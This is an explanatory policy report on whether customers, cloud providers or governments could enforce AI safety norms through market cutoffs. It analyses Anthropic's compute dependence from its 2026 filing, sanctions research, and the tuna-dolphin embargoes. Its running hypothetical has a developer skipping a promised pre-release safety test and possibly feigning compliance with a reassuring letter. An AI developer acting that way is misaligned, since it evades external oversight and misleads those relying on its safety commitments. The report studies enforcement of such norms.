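# Whether Cutting Off a Dominant Buyer or Compute Supplier Can Enforce AI Safety Norms

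## What a market cutoff is and what AI developers depend on

A market cutoff is a deliberate refusal to trade with a particular firm or state, or to let it into a market, in order to change what it does or can do. Familiar examples are embargoes and trade sanctions, most of which governments impose. Companies also use cutoffs, as when a retailer stops buying from a clothing factory because of its working conditions. A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they rent or buy enormous amounts of computing from a few others. This dependence raises the question of whether a cutoff, or the threat of one, would make AI developers follow safety rules.

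Suppose a developer has agreed to let outside evaluators test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. The test takes six weeks and a rival is about to launch, so the developer releases its model without the test. Its largest customer then threatens to leave, or the cloud provider that rents it the machines the model runs on threatens to end the contract. Would the developer run the test, and would it run the next one?

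The sender is the customer, cloud provider or government that threatens or imposes the cutoff, and the target is the AI developer. The Pentagon was the sender in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A dominant buyer is a customer that takes so much of a seller's output that losing its business would be costly. A whole market can also be a dominant buyer if it acts as a unit. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A compute supplier makes those chips or the equipment for them, or rents out capacity built on them.

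The promise to test is a safety norm, meaning a rule or shared expectation about how companies develop, test, secure or use AI, whether or not it is law. Some norms are easier to enforce from outside than others. A customer can find out whether an evaluator received a model. It would have more trouble checking whether Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for when stronger safeguards apply. One of the policy's triggers is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it might meet this definition imminently. Anthropic based that warning on internal estimates, which a customer would have to take largely on trust.

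### Three aims

A sender may want to change the developer's conduct, so that it runs the test. It may want to limit the developer's capability, so that with less compute the developer builds weaker models or builds them later, regardless of its views on testing. Or it may want to signal disapproval to the developer, to other developers or to the sender's own public. Francesco Giumelli, a political scientist, sorted the purposes of international sanctions in nearly the same way in *Coercing, Constraining and Signalling* (2011).

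A cutoff or the threat of one can limit a developer's capability, change its conduct, or send a signal to other developers, and it can easily do one without the others. Suppose the cloud provider carries out its threat and the developer needs five months to move to another one. It trains nothing large in that time, then resumes, and still does not test. The cutoff has limited its capability for five months without changing its conduct. Now suppose the developer gives in on the day the threat arrives. It changes its conduct and loses no capability, but anyone counting only imposed cutoffs would miss this success because none took place. A customer that leaves with a public letter may do the developer almost no harm and still show other developers what it will not tolerate.

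The aims also call for different designs. A sender that wants to change the target's conduct needs a release condition, which sets out what the target must do and demonstrate for the cutoff to end, and the target must believe the sender will honour it. A sender that mainly wants to weaken a developer has no reason to offer such a condition, and a target that suspects this motive has little reason to comply, since it would not expect compliance to restore its chip supply. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China mostly aim to limit capability. Slowing a Chinese developer down achieves part of that aim, but it does not mean the developer has adopted a safety norm.

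The evidence needed to judge a cutoff depends on its aim. If the aim is to change a developer's conduct, the test is whether the developer did something it would not otherwise have done. If the aim is to limit its capability, the test is how its compute or models compare with those it would have had without the cutoff. A cutoff meant as a signal would work by changing other people's expectations, which are harder to observe than a developer's conduct or capability.

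### Dependence and chokepoints

The strength of a threat to stop trading depends on how much each side needs the other. In his classic account, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade can benefit both partners, but the power to interrupt it gives influence to the partner that would lose less. One of his main cases was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in southeastern Europe. Germany took a large part of Bulgaria's exports but got very little of its imports from Bulgaria, so stopping this trade would have badly disrupted Bulgaria's economy with little effect on Germany's.

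Hirschman also asked how long and how painful the adjustment would be, which matters as much as the size of the trade. A developer that loses $500 million a month will lose $6 billion if it needs a year to find other customers, but $500 million if it needs only a month. In this report, replacement means the search for other customers, suppliers or technology to make up for what a cutoff removed. The faster replacement is, the less leverage the sender has. The sender also loses a customer or supplier and needs time to find another, so its losses must be calculated in the same way.

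Hirschman's argument is mostly about pairs of countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman turned to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Much of the world's finance and data passes through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the Belgium-based service banks use to send each other payment messages. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they called the chokepoint effect. The target doesn't have to trade with that state, as long as it needs the hub. But the state needs legal power over the firms that run the hub, and institutions able to use that power.

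A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that refusal by one or a few is hard to get around. Farrell and Newman wrote about states, but a company at a chokepoint can also refuse service on its own. Unlike a state, it answers to shareholders and stands to lose revenue.

### The supply chain

AI's supply chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the commercial machines that use it. In the next stage, fabrication, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and made a larger share of the most advanced chips.

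Chip design is less concentrated than it first looks. Estimates from 2025 commonly put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% or more, but they differ on whether to include the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which a large developer might turn to if Nvidia refused to supply it. Anthropic already runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and processors from Nvidia and AMD, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) noted.

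Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then assemble the chips into servers. Foxconn, the biggest, says it has about 40% of the AI server market. Cloud companies install the servers and rent out the capacity. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. Those figures cover every kind of cloud computing. Smaller firms such as Nscale and Lambda specialise in renting out AI chips. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are next in the chain, followed by their customers, who range from individual subscribers to governments.

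These shares date from 2025 and may have changed since, but the supply chain will probably still have the fewest suppliers at the top and more further down. This creates a trade-off for anyone trying to enforce a norm, because the suppliers best able to target a single developer are also the easiest to replace. ASML sells machines to chipmakers and can't control which developer uses a given chip, so its refusal to sell would affect a whole country's industry, or the whole world's. A cloud provider knows who its customer is and can cut off that customer alone, but the customer can turn to several other providers.

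### One developer's position: Anthropic

Anthropic's dependence is unusually well documented because the company had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Anthropic told investors that its ability to build and deploy models depends on "access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

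The October version left the total of Anthropic's commitments blank. Rijo reported that an amendment of 2 November put it at about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Together the two amounts come to a little over $1 trillion.

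Lower figures still circulate, and most are older or narrower. Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion on the day of the first filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cited a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, taken from an earlier confidential draft, and a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion that mixed firm commitments with possible spending. Reuters also reported that about 80% of the spending in the confidential draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

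Six items make up most of the known detail. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) gives most of the amounts in the October filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended minimums and their end dates. It comes from a small newsletter, but its amounts agree with the other accounts.

| Supplier | Amount | Kind of commitment | Source |
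|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases | Hindustan Times |
| Partners in "Anthropic Direct" | $125.2 billion | Five-year data-centre leases, excluding interest | Forlini |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Cloud capacity to 2033 | Sean |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Compute to 2029 | Forlini |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Cloud capacity to 2036 | Sean |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Cloud capacity to 2033 | Sean |

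The amounts mix minimums with ceilings and come from different versions of the filing, so their sum would not be meaningful. No supplier in the table accounts for more than about a fifth of the $895.4 billion, but supply is more concentrated further up the chain. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs, so the Broadcom and Google commitments probably depend on the same family of chips. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also named its reliance on TSMC's factories in Taiwan as a significant vulnerability. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic said TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

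The evidence is mixed on how quickly Anthropic could replace a supplier that stopped serving it. The company has spent years building software that assigns work to different chips in different clouds, which Forlini described as a way to lower costs and depend less on any one provider. "Anthropic Direct", its plan to lease data centres that partners set up for it, serves the same purpose. Yet Anthropic also warned that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", according to Hindustan Times.

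A rich developer can evidently get a great deal of compute without a long contract if it pays enough. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Rijo reported this as a main reason for the quarter's operating loss of $567 million. Sean put the quarter's total compute and infrastructure bill at $9.9 billion, so about half of it was for short-term capacity if the two figures count costs in the same way. It is less clear that a developer could still get this much compute after a large supplier had cut it off for breaking a safety norm, because other suppliers might hesitate to sell to it.

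A partial loss of compute could also limit the capability of a developer's later models without reducing its current sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Because Anthropic uses one pool of compute for all of these, it could in principle lose a quarter of its capacity and still serve every customer by taking the whole loss in research.

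Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic. They have also invested in it, use its models, compete with it and resell Claude to their own cloud customers. Sales through the three made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. A cloud provider that broke with Anthropic completely could take away both computing power and a sales channel, though some of the provider's customers would presumably keep buying from Anthropic directly.

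Owning shares gives these companies less power over Anthropic than supplying its compute does. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% and Google has 6.6% or more, according to Bloomberg calculations carried by Hindustan Times. But Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the voting power on ordinary matters, according to the cover of Anthropic's filing. An investor that wanted Anthropic to run a test it had skipped could not outvote the founders. It could threaten to withhold compute, but doing so would cost it business. Sean estimated that Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the order backlog of Amazon's cloud business.

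Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect is also present. Forlini reported Anthropic's warning that its cloud providers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs. This insight is of limited use for enforcing a safety norm, because a supplier can see how much capacity its customer is using without learning whether anyone tested the model.

Anthropic sells to thousands of customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that customers can cut their usage or leave with limited or no notice. A buyer can therefore easily carry out a threat to leave, but the force of that threat depends on the buyer's share of revenue. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied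 12% of revenue in 2025, but in the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10% and the five largest together supplied about 25%.

Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $33.2 billion, so its largest customer spent at most about $3.3 billion. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, so it could have lost that customer and still grown. Tom's Hardware quotes the company telling investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". While that remains true, capacity that one customer gives up can go to another. By Hirschman's measure, no single firm is a dominant buyer of Anthropic's output, and a buyer's cutoff would require many customers to act together or a government to close a market to the company.

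A loss on that scale would be more serious because Anthropic would still have to pay for compute. Sean counted $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the twelve months after September 2026. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, according to Kahn. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Those holdings alone would cover nearly two years of compute payments at that rate, leaving aside every other expense. At the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its own share sale would bring in another $56 billion to $62 billion before fees. Money can keep a developer operating through a long loss of customers, but it helps with a loss of compute only if another supplier has machines to rent.

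## How a target decides whether to comply

A developer that could survive a cutoff may still give in to avoid its cost. For example, the developer that released its model without the promised six-week test now faces a customer's threat to leave. If it complies, it has to withdraw the model for six weeks and lose sales to its rival, and it may encourage the customer to demand more. If it refuses, it may lose the customer. The choice depends on the expected cost of each option, so a threat that would be very expensive for the developer if carried out can still fail if the developer thinks the customer is unlikely to leave.

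### Comparing the costs

The comparison needs five quantities:

- D is the loss from the cutoff after replacement. If the customer pays $500 million a month and the developer needs four months to find others, D is $2 billion.
- p is the chance, in the developer's view, that the customer will carry out its threat.
- K is the cost of complying, here the sales lost in six weeks.
- F is the cost of inviting further demands, from this customer or from others who see the developer give in.
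- a is the chance that compliance ends the matter.

If the developer resists, its expected cost is pD. If it complies, it pays K and F for certain. There is also a chance of 1 − a that compliance settles nothing, and the developer then still faces the original threat, which has an expected cost of pD. The expected cost of complying is therefore K + F + (1 − a)pD, and complying is cheaper when

K + F + (1 − a)pD < pD.

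Subtracting (1 − a)pD from both sides leaves

K + F < a × p × D.

The right-hand side is a threshold, the most that the developer would pay to comply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that K is $0.7 billion and F is $0.3 billion, so complying costs $1 billion before counting any remaining risk. If D is $2 billion, p is 0.5 and a is 0.8, the threshold is $0.8 billion. The developer resists, because the expected cost is $1 billion for resisting and $1.2 billion for complying. If the developer would need eight months to replace the customer, D is $4 billion and the threshold is $1.6 billion. It then complies, because the expected cost is $2 billion for resisting and $1.4 billion for complying.

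| Situation, with K + F at $1 billion | D | p | a | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 billion | 0.5 | 0.8 | $0.8 billion | Resist |
| Customer harder to replace | $4 billion | 0.5 | 0.8 | $1.6 billion | Comply |
| Threat more believable | $2 billion | 0.9 | 0.8 | $1.44 billion | Comply |
| Customer harder to replace, release condition vague | $4 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 | $0.8 billion | Resist |
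| Enormous loss, release condition very vague | $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.15 | $0.75 billion | Resist |

Because a, p and D multiply, a low value of one can cancel a high value of another, so a vague release condition can undo a severe penalty. If a is 0.15, a threatened loss of $10 billion gives the developer slightly less reason to comply than a threatened loss of $2 billion did in the starting case. If a is zero, no penalty is large enough, because the developer faces the same risk whether or not it complies, and refusing saves the cost of the test.

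The inequality assumes that the developer has to decide before the cutoff begins. If the developer could wait for the customer to leave, run the test and get the contract back the next day, it would have little reason to act on a threat that might be a bluff. A threat works in advance because some of the loss is hard to reverse. For instance, the customer might sign a two-year contract with a rival.

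It also leaves out the option of pretending to comply. If the customer can't see whether the test took place, the developer may be able to satisfy it with a reassuring letter, which costs much less than K. An honest developer also can't prove that it complied, which lowers a. Norms that outsiders can't check are therefore hard to enforce even with a large D. Success with one model doesn't carry over to the next, because the developer will make the comparison again with a new K and a new estimate of whether the customer would leave.

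### Assurances

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about military coercion, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a threat needs an assurance. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for taking another step must also convince him that stopping will keep him safe. If the intruder expects the guard to shoot anyway, he may as well keep walking.

A customer can make a developer more confident that complying will end a cutoff by stating exactly what the developer must do. A demand to take safety more seriously leaves the developer guessing what would satisfy it. A better condition names the test, the evaluator, the deadline and the report that will count as proof, and commits the customer to keeping its contract once the report arrives. The cutoff is also less likely to end if more people have to agree. If three offices of one government must each approve the end of a cutoff, and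 each independently has a 0.9 probability of doing so, the chance that all three approve is about 0.73.

Rewards can help with both a and K. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) points out that once extensive sanctions are in place, a promise to lift them becomes an important reward. Its example is Libya, which handed over the Pan Am bombing suspects and later gave up its weapons of mass destruction programmes. A customer could lower K directly by paying the outside evaluators, or by promising to wait for the tested model rather than buy from the rival.

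### The fear of further demands

The idea behind F comes largely from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that states judge a concession partly by the disputes they expect to have later. Giving in may hand the sender something it can use in the next dispute and give the target a reputation for backing down. A target that expects many more disputes with the sender therefore has a high F.

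A sender that expects more disputes with the target is more eager to threaten, because it too cares about its reputation and relative strength and so will accept a damaging standoff. Senders are therefore quickest to threaten adversaries, even though adversaries concede least. They threaten allies only when the cutoff would hurt the ally a great deal and the sender very little. In those cases, Drezner expects significant concessions. Against an adversary, he expects moderate concessions at best, and minor ones if the two sides would lose similar amounts.

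His opening examples are Iraq, which gave up none of Kuwait under sanctions that cost it about half its pre-war national product, and Israel, where a new government agreed in 1992 to freeze new settlements in return for US loan guarantees. The contrast fits his theory, but the cases differ in more than F. Surrendering conquered territory is a much larger K than halting construction. Drezner also reports that the senders wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power but did not say so. If a government expects sanctions to last until it falls, its a is very low and it has little reason to meet the stated demands.

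Larger samples give the theory some support. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) reported statistical tests that strongly favoured it. In the cases that Hufbauer and his colleagues collected, sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when relations between sender and target had been cordial, 33% when they had been neutral and 19% when they had been antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. But when the demand was modest, senders did better against neutral targets (68%) than against friendly ones (50%).

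An AI developer's F would depend on who is asking. A hospital chain that wants one test before it installs a model probably has few further demands. A cloud provider that sells its own models might have many, and the developer could suspect it of using a safety norm to slow a competitor. F also depends on publicity. If the developer gives in quietly, other customers don't find out and F stays low.

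A public threat may raise p, because the customer would be embarrassed to back down. A customer can also make its threat more believable by first doing something that costs it money, such as moving a tenth of its work to a rival. Drezner describes research on this kind of signal, which works because a bluffing sender is less willing to pay for one.

### Why the targets that would yield are often missing

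Targets that give in to a threat never appear in a count of imposed cutoffs, and they tend to be the ones that were easiest to move. Suppose ten developers differ only in K + F, which is $0.1 billion for the first, $0.3 billion for the second and so on up to $1.9 billion. Each faces a loss of $2 billion, with p at 0.9 and a at 0.8. The threshold is $1.44 billion, so seven comply at once. The sender then cuts off the other three. The loss is now certain, so p rises to 1 and the threshold to $1.6 billion, and one more developer complies. The penalty was the same throughout, but the threat worked on seven out of ten developers and the cutoff on one out of three, because those three had the most to lose by complying.

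This result depends on the threat being believable. If the developers put p at 0.5, the threshold starts at $0.8 billion and only four of them comply. Four of the other six would give in once cut off, so the cutoff looks more effective than the threat. Both versions assume that each developer considers only its current choice and that the whole loss is still to come when the cutoff begins. The argument that targets yield early is a good reason to count threats, but it isn't enough to determine whether threats work more often than cutoffs.

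*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases built partly to test this argument. Researchers searched news archives for cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policies, then summarized each case and had coders classify it. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in 567. Counting negotiated settlements as successes, senders succeeded 576 times, and 262 of those successes (45%) came before they imposed anything, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would have missed them.

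The success rates in these cases can't show that threats work better than sanctions. Senders succeeded in 46% of the cases that ended with a threat (262 of 567) and in 37% of those that reached sanctions (314 of 845). But the 46% leaves out threats that failed and led to sanctions, because those cases are among the 845. If all 1,412 cases had begun with a threat, threats would have succeeded only 19% of the time. The true success rate for threats is therefore between 19% and 46%, counting unresolved cases as failures, and that range includes the 37% for sanctions.

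### What researchers count as success

Researchers at what is now the Peterson Institute for International Economics began the most influential record of sanctions in 1982. They first reported that sanctions had achieved their foreign policy aims in about a third of cases. In their 1990 edition, they claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, again about a third. For the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues drew on 174 case studies from the First World War to 2000. They judged sanctions successful in 51% of cases with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and in 30% of all others.

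The 1990 edition gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. Since 4 × 2 is 8, a success needed at least 3 on both scales. A 3 for contribution meant a "modest contribution", so a case could count as a success even if sanctions weren't the main cause.

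The political scientist Robert Pape rejected this standard in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or used, and had no more credible reason for conceding. He kept five of the 40 claimed successes. In 18 cases he judged that force had decided the outcome, through military defeat, a threat of attack or a foreign-sponsored coup. In eight he found no meaningful concession. Six were trade disputes or otherwise outside his definition of sanctions, and three were indeterminate. Five successes in 115 cases is about 4%.

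Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied that it had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they alone had caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Both have a point, because they were answering different questions. Elliott's standard suits a government that already plans to use its army and wants to know whether sanctions will help. A customer or cloud provider has no army, so Pape's standard is better for judging what it could achieve. The successes he attributed to force provide very little evidence of what a company could do by withdrawing its business.

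Pape's standard is also useful for AI cases. A developer that starts testing a month after a customer's threat may have done so because of the threat, because a regulator was about to require the test, or because its last model had embarrassed it. To separate such causes, Pape relied mainly on timing and on credible statements from the decision-makers at the time. Both may be hard to get from a private company.

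TIES is broader than either of these counts. It includes threats that senders never carried out, and 48% of its cases are purely about trade, which Pape excluded on principle. Under its strict measure, 384 cases are successes, meaning the target gave in partly or fully. Adding negotiated settlements, in which the sender also concedes something, raises the total to 576. Only 1,024 cases have known outcomes, so each success rate depends heavily on whether the other 388 are counted as failures or left out.

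| Record | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition | 115 | Positive result, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | About a third |
| Pape, recount of that edition | 115 | Significant concession with no more credible explanation | About 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 | Target gives in partly or fully | 27%, or 37.5% of known outcomes |
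| Morgan and colleagues, broad | 1,412 | As above, or a negotiated settlement | 41%, or 56% of known outcomes |

TIES counts each target as a separate case, which also affects its rates because one campaign can produce dozens of cases. Between 2000 and 2005 the United States threatened many countries to get Americans exempted from prosecution by the International Criminal Court, and those threats make up 71 of the 186 non-trade cases in that period.

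The more recent Global Sanctions Data Base, in its fourth release, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to the end of 2023, 223 of them new. It grades degrees of success instead of sorting cases into success or failure, so its success rate will depend on which grades a researcher counts. These collections also overlap. The University of Konstanz's *EUSANCT*, which covers 325 threats and sanctions by the European Union, the United States and the United Nations between 1989 and 2015, merges TIES with the Hufbauer data and another dataset. Agreement between such sources is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between datasets collected independently.

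The factors associated with success are more useful than these percentages, which don't give the chance that a particular threat will succeed. The 2007 edition's data on those factors offer a rough check on the inequality. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national product, and failed ones 1.6%. That difference fits D, the better record with modest goals fits K, and the better record against friendly targets fits F. The sender's share of the target's trade differed less, averaging 33% in successes and 29% in failures, as one would expect if the loss that remains after replacement matters more than the volume of trade.

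Hufbauer and colleagues also advise senders to impose sanctions at full strength from the start. A further reason to do so is that gradual sanctions give the target time to find replacements. For example, a customer that cuts its spending by a tenth each month gives a developer ten months to find other buyers.

These are correlations from cases in which senders chose their targets. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the earlier data with a different statistical method and found problems serious enough to affect the study's policy recommendations. The 2007 edition's own regressions support the importance of the goal, the cost to the target and prior relations, but not of several other factors that the book presents as important. It has no direct measure of p or a. TIES comes closer, since its coders recorded how committed the sender seemed and how clearly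 it identified the offending behaviour, but neither is the same as the target's own estimate.

### From states to firms

The targets in all of this evidence are states. Companies sometimes act as senders. Drezner mentions that in December 1996 the diamond company De Beers threatened to stop buying Russian diamonds unless the government gave it monopoly control over raw diamond exports. That was a commercial demand on a government, which is very different from a safety demand on a company. The inequality applies to any target that weighs costs, but a firm may weigh them differently than a state does.

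Pape excluded trade disputes on the grounds that a state in one does whatever it expects will make it richest. In a political dispute, a state knows that giving in would leave it better off economically, and it decides whether its aim is worth the loss. A company resembles the state in a trade dispute, because K, F and D are mostly financial for it. It also lacks the nationalism that, in Pape's account, makes whole societies willing to endure punishment. A cutoff might therefore get a firm to comply more easily than the record of political sanctions suggests. But some developers' leaders care about more than profit. If they want above all to be the first to build a particular technology, K for a six-week delay may be far greater than the lost sales.

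A firm can also go bankrupt. Iraq's government stayed in power after the country lost half its national product, but a developer that lost half its revenue while still owing for its compute might not last a year. Managers who fear bankruptcy may pay more than the threshold to avoid it. Owners of a firm that is already failing have the opposite incentive. They can lose no more than their shares are worth, so they may gamble that the threat is a bluff. Bankruptcy wouldn't enforce the norm, because creditors could sell the developer's models to a buyer that had never promised to test them.

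Unlike a state, a company can move. This might put a developer beyond the reach of one government, but it wouldn't help much against a supplier whose chips it needs wherever it goes. A developer can also sell itself to a larger company. If the acquirer owns data centres or brings its own customers, D falls immediately. The sale may also put the release condition in doubt, because either the new owner or the customer might not honour what the old management agreed.

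The length of a dispute also affects governments and developers differently. TIES cases with known end dates lasted 2.43 years on average, and about half ended within a year. A government can plan for a dispute of that length, but even a few months without enough compute could be decisive for a developer whose rival is about to launch. This makes D larger for a supplier's threat than an estimate based on monthly cost alone.

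Investors can put pressure on a firm much as citizens can on a government. Pape distinguished sanctions that persuade a government directly from those that work through its public. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded more often against democracies (47%) than against autocracies (28%), though their regressions support this only modestly. In Drezner's Israeli example, the prime minister who refused the US demand lost an election, and his successor accepted it. Shareholders can act faster than voters because they can sell on the day a threat becomes public, and at many companies they can replace the directors. This would be hard at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote them on ordinary matters. Shareholders could still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but the founders would decide whether that was worse than running the test.

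## When exclusion from a large market has changed sellers' conduct

A seller shut out of a market loses only what it can't earn elsewhere. Suppose a farming company sells $100 million of barley a year to one country, and that country stops buying. If other buyers take the whole crop at a 20% discount, the company loses $20 million a year. If they take only a third of it at a 10% discount, it loses $70 million. In general, if R is the yearly revenue from the closed market, q the fraction of the goods that other buyers take and d their discount, the yearly loss is

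R × (1 − q(1 − d)).

D, the loss after replacement in the target's comparison of costs, is the sum of the yearly losses over the time the market stays closed. Sellers tend to find more buyers over time, so q rises and the yearly loss shrinks.

Unlike crop exporters, AI developers generally have no unsold goods to redirect to another market. Losing a chatbot's Italian customers doesn't give its developer more to sell in Japan, so q is close to zero. The exception is a developer as short of compute as Anthropic, which can use the freed capacity to serve other customers, so its q may be close to one.

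The cost of complying, K, is mostly the cost of making a version of the product that the market will accept. K is lower if the seller can make that version for one market alone, but then its conduct elsewhere stays the same. The buyer also has to be able to check whether the seller complied, and inspecting the product may not be enough, since a customs officer can't tell from a can of tuna how the crew caught the fish.

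### Tuna and dolphins

In the eastern tropical Pacific, yellowfin tuna swim beneath schools of dolphins. Fishing crews chase the dolphins with speedboats and close a net around them to catch the tuna underneath. Dolphins that get tangled in the net drown. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) puts the worst year at about 550,000 deaths, in 1961. By 1980 the toll had fallen to about 20,000. By then, crews had learned to reverse their ships so that the edge of the net sank and the dolphins could escape, and Congress had passed a law to protect marine mammals.

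The dolphin death toll then rose again. The US tightened its rules in 1981, and many US ships responded by registering in other countries or fishing elsewhere, while foreign fleets grew. Deaths reached 133,000 in 1986, most of them in foreign nets. Congress had already required countries exporting tuna to the US to meet a standard comparable to the US fleet's or face an embargo, and it tightened that requirement in 1988.

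In April 1990 the three largest US canners, StarKist, Chicken of the Sea and Bumble Bee, announced that they would stop buying tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins. An activist's undercover film of dolphins dying had appeared on national television, and environmental groups were organising a boycott. Later that year Congress made the same condition a requirement for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe". The United States embargoed tuna from Mexico in February 1991 and later extended the embargo to eleven more countries.

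Foreign and US boats together killed about 52,000 dolphins in 1990 and about 2,000 in 1998, and they have killed around a thousand a year since 2000.

However, the fleets did not do what the canners had asked. Mexico's boats kept setting nets on dolphins and sold their catch mainly at home and in other countries that would take it. Crews from nine countries still fish this way, and in 2018 the method produced about 61% of the yellowfin that net-fishing ships caught in the eastern Pacific. But fewer dolphins died in the process. In the La Jolla Agreement of 1992, the fishing countries gave each ship its own yearly limit on dolphin deaths. A ship that reached its limit had to stop setting on dolphins, so a careless captain could no longer use up an allowance shared with other ships.

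Accounts differ on how much of this was due to the loss of the US market. Ballance and colleagues write that the wish to regain access to it was the basis for the La Jolla Agreement and for the observers who now sail on every large ship. IATP's *The Crumbling of a Fragile Alliance*, published by a US trade-policy institute, gives more credit to the agreements, because years of embargoes had not brought deaths down to a sustainable level. The two accounts are compatible if the embargoes led the fleets to negotiate and the agreements then brought deaths down further. The yearly totals don't show how much the canners' refusal added. Deaths in 1990 were less than half those in 1986, but the 1990 total includes months before and after the announcement. Hufbauer and colleagues would probably count this as a success to which exclusion contributed. Pape's stricter standard is harder to meet, because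 the fleets never conceded the original demand.

The United States didn't keep its side of what the fleets thought was a bargain. In 1995, the United States and eleven other countries signed a declaration that promised stricter limits. Some of them expected Congress to lift the embargoes in return and to let the label cover any tuna caught without a dolphin dying. Congress made the new label depend on research into whether the chase itself harmed dolphins. The US government approved the new label at the end of 2002, but environmental groups sued the same day and the courts blocked it. Mexico fought the US labeling rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO) from 2008 and in 2017 won the right to impose $163 million a year in trade sanctions. The WTO later accepted a revised version of the rules.

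Dolphin deaths stayed low, even though a target treated like this would be expected to stop complying. Perhaps K had become small, because crews had the equipment and skills by then and losing a net full of dolphins also wastes their time. The limits were also part of a binding 1998 treaty, whose members created their own dolphin-safe label that other markets could accept.

Checking compliance was the expensive part. When the canners made their announcement, industry officials told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that foreign boats would keep fishing without US observers. One predicted that freezer ships would mix tuna from different fishing grounds and that inspectors would be unable to tell which was dolphin-safe. The eventual solution was to put observers on the fishing boats, where the evidence was. But observers can only count the dolphins that die in the net. Nobody has published a new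 estimate of the dolphin populations since 2006, partly because paying for observers leaves less money for surveys, and it remains unclear how far the populations have recovered.

### The EU's yellow and red cards

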